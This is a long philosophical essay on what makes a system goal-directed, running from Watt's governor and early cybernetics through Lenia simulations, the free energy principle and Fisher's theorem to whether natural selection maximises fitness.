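James Watt's governor kept steam engines running at a steady speed without an explicit goal. The engine's flywheel turned a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the flywheel sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage began to close the steam valve. When it slowed down, the balls dropped and the valve opened. The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared the governor with a program that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate an adjustment and move the valve. He argued that the governor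 does the same job without representing anything.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) sets out this argument and the philosopher William Bechtel's replies to it. Much of the dispute is about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder held that the angle only correlates with the speed, and imperfectly, because the arms take time to respond. Bechtel answered that the valve mechanism uses the angle as an indicator of the speed, and that an inaccurate representation is still a representation. Hutson thinks people resist Bechtel's conclusion because the arms physically force the valve shut instead of just transmitting information to it. But many other mechanisms could transmit the same information, and Hutson takes this as a reason to call the angle a representation.

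Even if Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms represents the engine's actual speed, not its target speed. Nothing in the governor represents the target speed, which depends on the weight of the balls, the shape of the linkage and the load on the engine. The governor is also a proportional controller. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open, which requires the arms to hang lower and the engine to run slightly slower.

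The thermostat is more like the governor than it seems. In many older models, a metal strip bends as it warms until it breaks an electrical contact, and the dial moves the contact. The device never calculates a difference between two temperatures. An engineer could give the governor a similar control by adding a screw that alters the linkage and marking it with speeds. A set point is therefore better evidence that a device's target is easy to change than that the device represents a goal.

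### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose by what an object does, leaving aside its internal structure. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. A ball rolling into a valley is therefore passive. They call active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, although people make clocks for a purpose,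 because its movement has no particular final condition.

The essay reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by how far the system still is from its goal. Negative feedback avoids the common objection that teleology makes a future event cause a present one, because a torpedo homing in on a ship responds to signals the ship is giving off now, not to the later collision.

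Rosenblueth and colleagues are less clear about whether all purpose requires feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also list purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too quick for the frog to correct. These statements could be reconciled if signals from the fly guided the frog's aim before the strike. The frog's behaviour would then be robust to the fly's movements before the strike but not during it.

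They also describe what happens when feedback overcorrects. A machine that steers towards a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and swing further each time until it misses. The controller with *k* = 2.5 behaves this way. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this closely resembled the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

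The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, questioned whether anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener asked in reply what difference it would make to the analysis if a car chasing a man along a road had mechanical sensors and controls instead of a driver. This is a good argument that a goal can be identified from the car's movements whatever is steering it, but it doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the car or only to whoever built it.

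### Plasticity and persistence

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a more exact test of goal-directedness, called directive correlation. Suppose a gun hits an aircraft. The gun's aim and the aircraft's position when the shell arrived both depended on the aircraft's earlier position. If that earlier position had been different, within certain limits, the gun would have been aimed elsewhere and still hit the aircraft. Sommerhoff's definition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a lucky shot does not satisfy it.

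Plasticity and persistence, the philosopher Ernest Nagel's two signs of goal-directedness, became the standard terms. Babcock and McShea (2021) illustrate them in *An externalist teleology* with a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. Plasticity is the torpedo's ability to find a path to the ship from many release points. Persistence is its tendency to return to such a path after a current drags it away. Plasticity corresponds closely to the broad basin in Flint's definition, and persistence to the recovery from perturbations.

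A pendulum also shows both signs, since it comes to rest at the same point from many starting positions and returns there after a push. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variable changed by a disturbance be independent of the variable that compensates for it. In a pendulum, the displacement fixes the restoring force, so neither can vary without the other. A room with a furnace meets the requirement, because the room can be cold while the furnace is off.

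But the room's variables are independent only if we ignore the thermostat. While the thermostat is working, the temperature determines whether the furnace is on, much as the pendulum's displacement determines the force. Nagel's condition therefore needs a principled way to separate a system's variables from the mechanism that connects them. Otherwise, we could ignore gravity and call the pendulum's variables independent too.

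### Missing goals and multiple goals

Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). The 1943 essay defines a goal as a relation to some other object, but a cat may wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse. An absent mouse sends out no signals, and the cat will never reach any final position relative to it. Yet the cat appears to be after a mouse just as much as if one were there.

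An obvious reply is that the cat's goal depends on what it would do if a mouse came out. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama consider a similar case, a migratory bird that keeps flying to a breeding ground that climate change has made uninhabitable, and argue that an attractor can still guide behaviour when the goal is no longer attainable. Strictly, though, a state that a system cannot reach isn't one of its attractors, so the reply has to refer to a different system, such as a cat at a hole with a mouse in it. Somebody then has to decide which changes to the actual situation are relevant.

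Scheffler's other difficulty is that the same behaviour may fit several goals. A homing torpedo that reaches a ship also reaches the ship's propellers and the source of the loudest noise. An experimenter can often help identify the goal by separating the possible ones. If the experimenter places a loudspeaker away from the ship and the torpedo heads for the loudspeaker, its target was the noise.

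Some descriptions of a system's goal are harder to tell apart. A torpedo might steer by comparing the sound at two microphones, one on each side. Its target could then be the source of the noise or a state in which both microphones receive equal sound. An experimenter could distinguish these by blocking one microphone, but such tests reveal more and more about the torpedo's mechanism. The more precisely we want to specify a goal, the more we have to consider the system's internal workings, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to leave out.

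### Why Heylighen excludes the ball

Heylighen argues that treating a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor accounts for plasticity, persistence and negative feedback together. It also accounts for two other traditional signs of goal-directedness, equifinality (different starting states lead to the same end) and coordination among a system's parts.

In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021), Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen apply the idea to the origin of life. They use a mathematical framework to identify which networks of chemical reactions can maintain themselves, and suggest that goal-directed systems could have developed from such networks. Earlier theories often began instead with sets of molecules that help to produce one another, but such sets tend to be too unstable and too dependent on their surroundings.

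A ball in a bowl meets every part of Heylighen's definition except the requirement to be far from equilibrium. He includes this requirement because the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness" (quoted in Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*). Principia Cybernetica Web gives a better reason. A merely stable system returns to equilibrium without doing work, whereas a goal-directed system must act to reach and hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A heated house in winter, for example, would cool if the heating stopped.

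Even so, the requirement does not match intuition very closely. A candle flame needs a constant supply of wax and oxygen and regains its shape after a gentle draught, so it seems to satisfy Heylighen's definition, though few people would say it has a goal.

### Patterns without energy

Lenia, the simulation that Cool and colleagues studied, is a smoother relative of the Game of Life. Each cell in its grid has a value between 0 and 1. To update a cell, the program calculates *U*, a weighted average of the cells around it, and a fixed function *G* turns this into growth or decay:

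new value = old value + Δ*t* × *G*(*U*),

where Δ*t* is the size of a time step. The program then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Under some versions of the rule, patterns form that travel across the grid and keep their shape. Researchers call these patterns creatures.

Cool and colleagues made parts of the grid invisible, so that no cell could use the values there. If 30 per cent of the weight in a cell's average fell on an invisible region, the average was calculated from the remaining 70 per cent. They placed four kinds of creature in ten environments with different invisible regions, starting each creature from the centre in 360 directions and running it for 2,000 steps.

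Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the invisible regions, although nobody had designed them to. One, the Orbium, began to turn left when a region lay ahead on its right, and turned more sharply as it got closer. Another often followed a region's edge. A third sometimes collapsed into a different shape and then moved off in the opposite direction. The fourth kind usually died when it met an invisible region. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but attribute it to the same dynamics that maintain a creature's shape rather than to any representation of danger.

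To find out how this worked, they put an invisible patch, three cells by three, at every point on each creature's body in turn. They counted a creature as recovered when its cell values again resembled those in a large sample of undisturbed creatures. The comparison ignored where on the grid the values were, so it could have treated two different shapes as the same, but in practice it reliably separated intact creatures from dead or transformed ones.

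Patches on the right generally made a creature turn left, and patches on the left made it turn right. Patches caused the largest turns right next to the places where they killed the creature or it failed to recover. The creature made large turns only when it took a long time to recover and became badly distorted on the way. Cool and colleagues infer that these disturbances had pushed it close to the edge of its basin of attraction. The fourth kind's vulnerable region extended along most of its front, so it rarely had a chance to turn before dying.

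A creature's shape and heading thus respond differently to disturbance. Its attractor contains the same shape at every position and in every orientation. After a disturbance the shape returns, but the creature may keep its new heading, much as a satellite keeps its new orbit after a push. Under Flint's definition, the creature is an optimising system with respect to its shape but not its heading. Because its heading can change, it can avoid an obstacle, but it won't necessarily turn the right way. Cool and colleagues note that each creature's rule could have produced a turn towards the invisible region instead.

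Heylighen's definition excludes these creatures because Lenia has no variable that corresponds to energy. The computer running Lenia uses energy, but so would a computer simulating a ball in a bowl, so this energy use cannot distinguish the creatures from the ball. Cool and colleagues object that the creatures meet many traditional criteria for goal-directedness. They suggest replacing the energy requirement with a scale based on the shape of a system's attractors and basins, on which the ball would rank near the bottom. They have not built such a scale, and their evidence comes from four creatures and one kind of disturbance.

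The objection seems sound. In these versions of Lenia, a cell with too little activity around it fades, so a creature lasts only while its cells keep reactivating one another. The creature is more like a flame or a tree, which needs upkeep, than a ball at rest. Such upkeep requires energy in physical systems, so energy is a useful sign of it, but a simulation can have the upkeep without the energy. Warren McCulloch, another founder of cybernetics, took a similar view of feedback in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, where he held that the information going round the circuit mattered and the energy did not.

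### Direction from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea look for the source of goal-directedness outside the system that has the goal. In their view, a homing torpedo finds a ship because the ship's sound surrounds the torpedo and can redirect it wherever it strays. The torpedo's electronics let it respond to the sound but contain no information about where the ship is. Babcock and McShea use the term "field" for any larger physical structure that contains a smaller thing and can guide it.

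Several experiments fit this account. Young sunflowers turn from east to west during the day, but stop in a greenhouse with a fixed light. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) also describes dung beetles, which roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line to escape thieves. The beetles use the Milky Way to keep their direction, and they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked their view of the sky.

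A field can also lie within an organism, as long as it is outside the part that it guides. The biologist Michael Levin cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of the remaining body, and the worm grew a head at each end. When Levin cut off both heads, both grew back, although the worm's genes had not changed. In Flint's terms, the treatment gave the worm a new target set. Babcock and McShea attribute this to a change in an electrical field that extends through the worm's body.

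Field theory also makes a claim about how convergence happens. It excludes interactions between things of similar size, such as collisions between billiard balls, because these do not produce persistence and plasticity. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) also denies that every evolutionary trend is goal-directed. But field theory does include a ball in a bowl as a minimal case, with the bowl as the field. Fields can be very diverse, and Babcock and McShea even treat a population of mosquitoes as a field that drives herds of caribou towards places with fewer insects.

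A harder problem is that the same field can guide different things to different goals. Some sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. Two turtles from different beaches may meet in the ocean and then swim in different directions. Each turtle can use the field to tell where it is, but something about the turtle must determine which beach it heads for. Similarly, the air in a room affects a thermostat but does not set its target of 20 degrees.

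Babcock and McShea could answer that whatever distinguishes the turtles is a field in the brain that guides smaller parts of the animal. They count wants and intentions among the fields that guide behaviour. This answer makes the theory harder to refute, but weakens its claim that direction always comes from outside, because at least part of the whole turtle's direction comes from within.

### Systems that maintain themselves

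Other philosophers of biology ask whether it matters to a system that it reaches its end state. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) separate target-directed processes from "terminal" ones, which run until they can go no further. A thrown stone falls until it hits the ground, and sugar spreads through tea until the concentration is the same everywhere. Neither process does work to reach its end state or has any condition that would count as satisfying it.

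Deacon and García-Valdecasas do not count a self-organising process, such as a whirlpool, as target-directed, because it uses up the conditions that sustain it. They propose that two such processes can protect each other if the waste product of one is an ingredient of the other. Deacon's model is a hypothetical structure called an autogen. In one process, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, a by-product of these reactions assembles itself into a shell, which encloses the molecules and stops the reactions before they run out of material. If the shell breaks, the molecules escape, the reactions start again, and new shells form.

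This account requires a beneficiary as well as convergence. A thermostat does work to hold a temperature for the people in the house, whereas the autogen's processes preserve the autogen itself. The account therefore excludes the ball, the flame and the thermostat considered on its own. It allows a goal-directed process to speed the growth of entropy, as when people stir coffee to make the sugar dissolve faster.

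Barandiaran and Rama reach a similar position by considering error. They argue that if a goal is just an attractor, a system can never fail, because wherever it ends up must have been its goal. Death would then be the ultimate goal of every living thing. This argument does not seem to refute Heylighen, who can describe failure as a system leaving one basin of attraction for another. His energy requirement also excludes death as a goal, because a dead body moves towards equilibrium. But that requirement does not explain why leaving the basin is a failure and not merely a change.

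Barandiaran and Rama's explanation is that the parts of a living system depend on one another. A heart that stops pumping has failed because the other organs need blood to keep themselves and the heart alive. They extend this to behaviour, where habits support one another and together make up an animal's way of life. To count as goal-directed, an action must begin in relation to a goal, adjust to obstacles, and end in a way that depends on the result. The animal should move on to something else if it succeeds, and try again, change its method or give up if it fails. A washing machine that repeats the same cycle because of a fault does none of these things.

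Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an experiment with infants of eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. Someone who recorded only the infant's hand movements might conclude that the target was A. Barandiaran and Rama treat reaching for A as a means to getting the toy, so they can call it an error.

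Accounts of this kind have trouble explaining goals that do not help a system maintain itself. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet the sting seems to be directed at something. One could explain the sting by its benefit to the colony or by past natural selection, but both explanations go beyond the bee's own self-maintenance. Lenia's creatures pose a different problem because they maintain themselves in the sense that their cells depend on one another, but they do no physical work and use no materials that could run out.

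### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes systems that stay within a characteristic range of states as if they were making inferences about the world. It uses surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for an observation that a system's model gives a probability of *p*. If a fish's model gives being in water a probability of 0.999 and being out of it 0.001, then being in water has a surprisal of about 0.001 bits and being out of it about 10 bits. A fish out of water can reduce its surprisal by getting back in.

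A system usually cannot calculate surprisal directly, so the theory uses a related quantity that is never smaller:

variational free energy = surprisal + the inaccuracy of the system's beliefs about what caused the observation.

The system can reduce this quantity by improving its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes. But the probabilities in the model reflect the states that the system usually occupies, so saying that a fish avoids surprising states is close to saying that it tends to stay in the states typical of fish. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, themselves call the description "somewhat tautological". They also note that nobody has established comparable descriptions for some open systems, including certain systems of reacting and diffusing chemicals.

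At this level, the principle describes convergence more than it sets a condition for it, and it excludes very little. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) draw a finer distinction, based on how far into the future a system's model extends. Weather and biological evolution can reduce free energy from moment to moment. Animals that plan can also compare the free energy they would expect after different actions. For Beni and Friston, only systems that can make this comparison have goals in the full sense. They treat a goal as a future state in the system's model, so a system can have a goal that is never realised. This gives them a simple answer to Scheffler's case of the cat without a mouse.

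The answer depends on whether the cat really contains such a model. Friston and colleagues say only that we can describe a system *as if* it were making inferences, and Beni and Friston refer to systems that plan or appear to plan. Suppose an animal appears to plan its route but chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule. If appearing to plan is enough, the animal has a model that extends into the future and therefore a goal in the full sense. If not, researchers have to look for the model inside the animal, and they cannot establish whether it is there by describing the animal's behaviour in terms of free energy.

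## Natural selection: when it converges, and when it maximises anything

A population of bacteria cannot store a model of its future, but populations still change in consistent directions, and the resulting organisms often look designed. Natural selection produces such changes when individuals differ from one another, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some types of individual leave more surviving offspring than others. A type's fitness is the average number of surviving offspring it leaves.

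### How a type spreads

Suppose a population reproduces without sex and contains two types, A and B, with fitnesses *a* and *b*. If a proportion *p* of the population is of type A, the mean fitness is

*m* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

and the proportion of type A in the next generation is

*p*′ = *pa* ÷ *m*.

This rule is the replicator update. It makes A commoner whenever A's fitness is above the mean.

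If A has a 10 per cent advantage, *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 1. A population with 1 per cent of A has a mean fitness of 1.001, and A's share rises to about 1.1 per cent in one generation. Each generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.1. For A to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. Since 1.1⁹⁶ is about 9,400 and 1.1⁹⁷ is about 10,400, this takes 97 generations, and A reaches a majority only after 49.

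The calculation uses only the current proportions and the two fitnesses. It contains no reference to an all-A population, yet the population approaches that state from any mixture. If someone kills most of the A individuals, leaving A at 5 per cent of the population, A is back at 99 per cent 80 generations later. By Flint's definition this is an optimising system, and its basin is every mixture that contains some A. A population without A stays that way unless a mutation introduces it, much as Flint's square-root program stays at a guess of zero.

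The formula also treats the population as infinitely large. In a real population, a new type can die out by chance even if it has an advantage. Suppose each A individual's number of surviving offspring follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1. The line descended from a single A individual then dies out about 82 per cent of the time. With twenty such individuals, the chance that all their lines die out is about 2 per cent.

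### The Price equation

The replicator update follows the proportions of types. In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that follows the average of any measurable trait, such as height. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, derives it by matching each individual in one generation with its descendants in the next:

change in average *z* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait. Its relative fitness, *w*, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. Δ*z* is the average value among its offspring minus its own value, and E means the average over all parents. The first term, the covariance cov(*w*, *z*), is the change due to selection. It is positive if parents with a larger *z* tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the change due to transmission, meaning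 any difference between parents and their own offspring.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 centimetres tall, with a relative fitness of 0.8, and half are 20 centimetres tall, with a relative fitness of 1.2. The covariance is 1, so if offspring match their parents exactly, the average height rises from 15 to 16 centimetres. If poorer soil makes every offspring 2 centimetres shorter than its parent, the second term is −2, and the average falls to 14 even though taller plants still leave more offspring.

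The Price equation is true of any two populations whose members can be matched, so it cannot show by itself that evolution optimises anything. It predicts nothing until somebody supplies the fitnesses and the differences between parents and offspring. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives it from the rule for the change in a product. Economists use the same algebra to divide a wage gap between two groups into the part due to differences in education and the part due to differences in how education is rewarded.

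### What Fisher's theorem guarantees

Ronald Fisher had made a similar division for fitness itself in 1930. Give each gene *i* an average effect *bᵢ*, which is how much carrying the gene changes an individual's fitness, on average, in the present population. Let *pᵢ* be the gene's frequency. In Frank's simplified version, the change in mean fitness over a generation is

Σ*bᵢ*Δ*pᵢ* + Σ*pᵢ*′Δ*bᵢ*,

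where the sums run over all the genes and a constant term. The first sum is the change that would occur if the gene frequencies changed but the genes' average effects did not. The second is the change due to shifts in those effects, for example because the climate or the rest of the population has changed.

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is that the first sum equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by the current mean fitness. The additive genetic variance is the variance in individuals' fitnesses as predicted by adding up the average effects of their genes. For example, when A and B are equally common, their fitnesses of 1.1 and 1 have a variance of 0.0025 and a mean of 1.05. Dividing the variance by the mean gives 0.00238, and the mean fitness rises by that amount, to 1.05238, because the two fitnesses stay constant.

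The theorem guarantees only that the first sum is not negative, because a variance never is. The second sum can be negative, and if it is larger in magnitude than the first, mean fitness falls.

For decades many biologists took the theorem to mean that populations always become better adapted. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, this reading shaped evolutionary theory until population geneticists found models in which mean fitness fell. Price showed in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the partial change. Fisher had complained about the misreading as early as 1941, and the same 1930 book contains an equation for the total change, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revives:

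rate of change of *M* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*.

*M* is mean fitness, measured here as the population's growth rate, and *W* is the additive genetic variance in fitness. *D* is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and the last term, in which *C* is a constant, represents the effects of crowding. Fisher thought evolution in other species probably contributed more to *D* than changes in climate did. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes a passage in which he expected deterioration and improvement to keep the general level of adaptation nearly constant.

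Grafen works out a case in which the best value of a trait keeps moving. Suppose the best beak length for a species of bird increases by 0.1 millimetres every generation, and selection closes 5 per cent of the gap between the average beak and the best one. The gap settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.05, or 2 millimetres, just as a proportional controller settles at a constant error under a constant disturbance. The beaks then get longer every generation without becoming better suited to the birds' surroundings.

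Grafen's model also shows that selection can raise mean fitness by reducing the spread of a trait around its best value. The theorem leaves out this increase, which Fisher's variance does not include.

Price was disappointed that the theorem covered only a partial change, and several later population geneticists have doubted that the partial change means much. Grafen replies that anyone who wants to express Darwin's argument mathematically has to separate the effect of selection from everything else, and that the critics offer no other way to do so. Frank compares Fisher's approach to isolating the effect of gravity on a falling body, whose actual path also depends on friction. It is reasonable to isolate gene frequencies because sexual reproduction reshuffles combinations of genes without changing how common each gene is. This seems a fair defence of the theorem as a description of the direction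 in which selection pushes, but predicting where a population will end up still requires the other terms.

### Selection that makes everyone worse off

In the prisoner's dilemma, two individuals each either cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose individuals meet at random, their payoffs are their numbers of surviving offspring, and offspring behave as their parents did. If a proportion *p* of the population cooperates, the fitnesses are

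cooperators: 3*p*; defectors: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

Defectors are ahead by 1 + *p*, whatever the mixture. The mean fitness is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls as cooperators become rarer. Starting with 1 per cent of defectors, the replicator update gives:

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.09 |
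| 13 | 0.2% | 1.01 |

Fisher's theorem holds throughout. When half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. By the theorem, selection raises mean fitness by 0.5625 ÷ 2.25 = 0.25. But the proportion of cooperators drops to a third, so everyone meets more defectors, which lowers mean fitness by 0.61. Overall, mean fitness falls by 0.36.

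Gardner discusses a similar case, in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours and everyone suffers as selfishness spreads. Gardner thinks the models in which mean fitness falls refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. Individual advantage still correctly predicts which way the population will change.

Under Flint's definition, the population is an optimising system whose target set is universal defection. Its basin contains every mixture with some defectors. If someone adds cooperators, the defectors displace them again. The definition applies even though the population ends at its lowest possible mean fitness.

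An ordering of states does not fit this case as easily. In the *Draft*, Altair leaves the choice of ordering to the analyst, but expects nearly every practical case to have a more or less objective one. Mean fitness, the obvious candidate, falls here as selection proceeds. Ranking populations by their proportion of defectors works, but an observer would probably think of it only after working out which strategy wins.

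A population can also converge without any lasting change in mean fitness. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) analyses a type whose fitness falls as it becomes more common. With one choice of numbers for the model, type A has a fitness of 2 − *p*, where *p* is A's share of the population, and type B always has a fitness of 1.6. A spreads at first because its fitness is nearly 2 when it is rare. Mean fitness rises from 1.6 to 1.64 by the time A reaches 20 per cent, then falls back to 1.6 as A reaches 40 per cent. The two types are then equally fit, and A's share returns to 40 per cent after a disturbance in either direction.

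### Selection that goes round in circles

Three types may beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win earns 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. In a population with 50 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, rock has a fitness of 1, paper 1.25 and scissors 0.75. Paper therefore spreads at the expense of scissors. Once paper is common, scissors recovers, which then favours rock. The mean fitness is always 1, because every contest divides 2 points between two individuals.

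If births and deaths happen continuously, the proportions follow a closed loop. A disturbance moves the population to a different loop, where it stays, so the population fails Flint's definition for the same reason an orbiting satellite does.

Small changes to the rules change the outcome. If a win earns 3 instead of 2, the continuous version spirals inwards until each type makes up a third of the population, so it becomes an optimising system. If a win earns 2 but the generations are separate, each generation overshoots and the loops widen. In a finite population, chance then eventually eliminates one of the types. If rock disappears first, scissors displaces paper and takes over, so the type that survives depends on the population's history.

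| Case | Where the population goes | Mean fitness | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% advantage | Almost entirely type A | Rises from 1 towards 1.1 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Universal defection | Falls from 3 to 1 | Yes |
| Advantage that fades as a type spreads | 40% A, 60% B | Rises from 1.6 to 1.64, then returns to 1.6 | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors, continuous, win earns 2 | Closed loop | Stays at 1 | No |

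### Whether organisms maximise their fitness

Mean fitness can also fall without social interactions. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran constructed a model with two interacting genes in which mean fitness declines even though the fitness of every gene combination stays the same. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that benefited a parent may harm an offspring that inherits it alongside different genes.

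*Fitness Maximization* (Birch, 2017) separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about individuals, and claims about where a population stops from claims about which way it moves. This gives four possible maximisation principles, and Birch argues that none of them entails another. The prisoner's dilemma shows how one can hold while another fails. When everyone defects, mean fitness is as low as it can be, yet each individual is doing the best it can, because switching to cooperation would earn it 0 instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by switching alone.

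Biologists who study animal behaviour mostly rely on the claim about individuals. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and then test the answer. In his "formal Darwinism" project, Grafen tries to justify this practice by proving links between equations for gene frequencies and the kind of optimisation problem economists use to describe a rational chooser. *Efficiency and Responsiveness in Evolution Model* quotes a statement from the project that biologists' idea of fitness maximisation is not captured by a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always moves in one direction as a dynamical system runs. Grafen does not claim that populations climb towards higher mean fitness, so the prisoner's dilemma does not refute him.

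Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant maximisation principle. The sickle-cell gene shows one difficulty. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the gene are fitter than people with two copies or none. Suppose their fitness is 1, compared with 0.9 for people with no copies and 0.2 for people with two. The gene's frequency then settles at 11 per cent, and only about a fifth of the population has one copy. Selection cannot give everyone one copy, because when both parents have one copy, on average half their children inherit either two copies or none.

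One reply is Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory", which compares an evolving population to a tram that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. For instance, a mutation that put both versions of the gene on one chromosome could eventually let everyone inherit both. But the theory does not predict when such a mutation will arise, and the population may stay at a temporary stop for a very long time. Birch thinks it more promising to look for principles that hold under particular conditions, and then show that those conditions held while a particular trait evolved.

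When relatives interact, biologists also have to decide which kind of fitness individuals might be maximising. A gene for helping sisters can spread even if helping reduces the helper's own number of offspring, because the sisters often carry the same gene. Gardner therefore uses inclusive fitness. It leaves out the effects of other individuals' behaviour on one's own reproduction and adds the effects of one's own behaviour on theirs, weighted by genetic relatedness, *r*. Selection favours helping if

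*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper. If a helper gives up one offspring so that a full sister, with *r* = ½, can raise three more, the total is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and helping spreads.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept the technical objections to a fully general maximisation result and adopt Birch's compromise of keeping inclusive fitness as a way of organising research.

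### Evolution and organisms as agents

Okasha distinguishes two things people may mean when they call selection an optimiser. They may be treating an organism as an agent whose goal is fitness, or treating evolution itself as an agent that chooses among variants, as people do when they talk about what Mother Nature wants.

Okasha thinks it is legitimate to treat an organism as an agent when its traits all serve the same overall goal. But some genes get into more than half of a male's sperm and can spread even if they make him less fertile, so it is misleading to treat him as a single agent with a single goal. Okasha is more critical of treating evolution as an agent. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* points out that populations climb towards higher mean fitness only under particular conditions, and even then usually not by the steepest route, so selection is a poor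 match for goal-directed choice.

In a reply to Okasha, Gardner (2019) argues that scientific concepts should be judged by their usefulness. In Gardner's view, the value of treating organisms as agents depends on whether it leads to testable predictions, and Okasha focuses too much on whether the description is accurate.

Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio is an example of such a prediction. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, who between them produce 160 young. Each male has 8 offspring on average and each female 2, so a parent gains four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Parents who produce more sons therefore leave more descendants, and males become more common until the numbers are equal. We can predict this result by asking how a parent could have the most grandchildren. If we assumed instead that evolution favoured whatever increased the population,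 we would probably predict far fewer males, since one male can often fertilise many females.

Gardner is right that the method works, but its success doesn't show that parents have this goal. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes how biologists treat fitness both as a measurable cause of changes in a population and as an apparent goal that explains how an organism's parts fit together. Fitness in the first role makes the sex ratio equal, whether or not any parent has a goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, similarly defend goal-based explanations partly because they are shorter and take less computation than a step-by-step account of the mechanism.

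### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process tries many candidates, evaluates each one, and keeps the better ones. For example, a program might test thousands of bridge designs and output the strongest. A control process acts on a single world and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can adjust its course in flight, but it cannot fly a thousand routes and then choose the best.

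We can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a random choice from the candidates. To judge a guided missile, we have to decide what would have happened if it had steered differently or not at all, and people may reasonably disagree about which alternatives to consider.

A controller can use selection internally. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game only once, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations. Selection can also produce controllers. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, and natural selection produced them by testing genes in the real world.

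Demski counts natural selection as a selection process but notes that it fits awkwardly. In an ordinary search only the final output matters, whereas in natural selection every candidate is an organism that actually lives and dies. The social examples raise a further problem, because Demski's typical selection process assumes that trying one candidate does not change the value of another. This holds for a type with a fixed 10 per cent advantage, but in rock-paper-scissors the value of each type depends on how common the others are, and no type is best overall. A population can therefore meet all three conditions for natural selection without searching for the best of anything.

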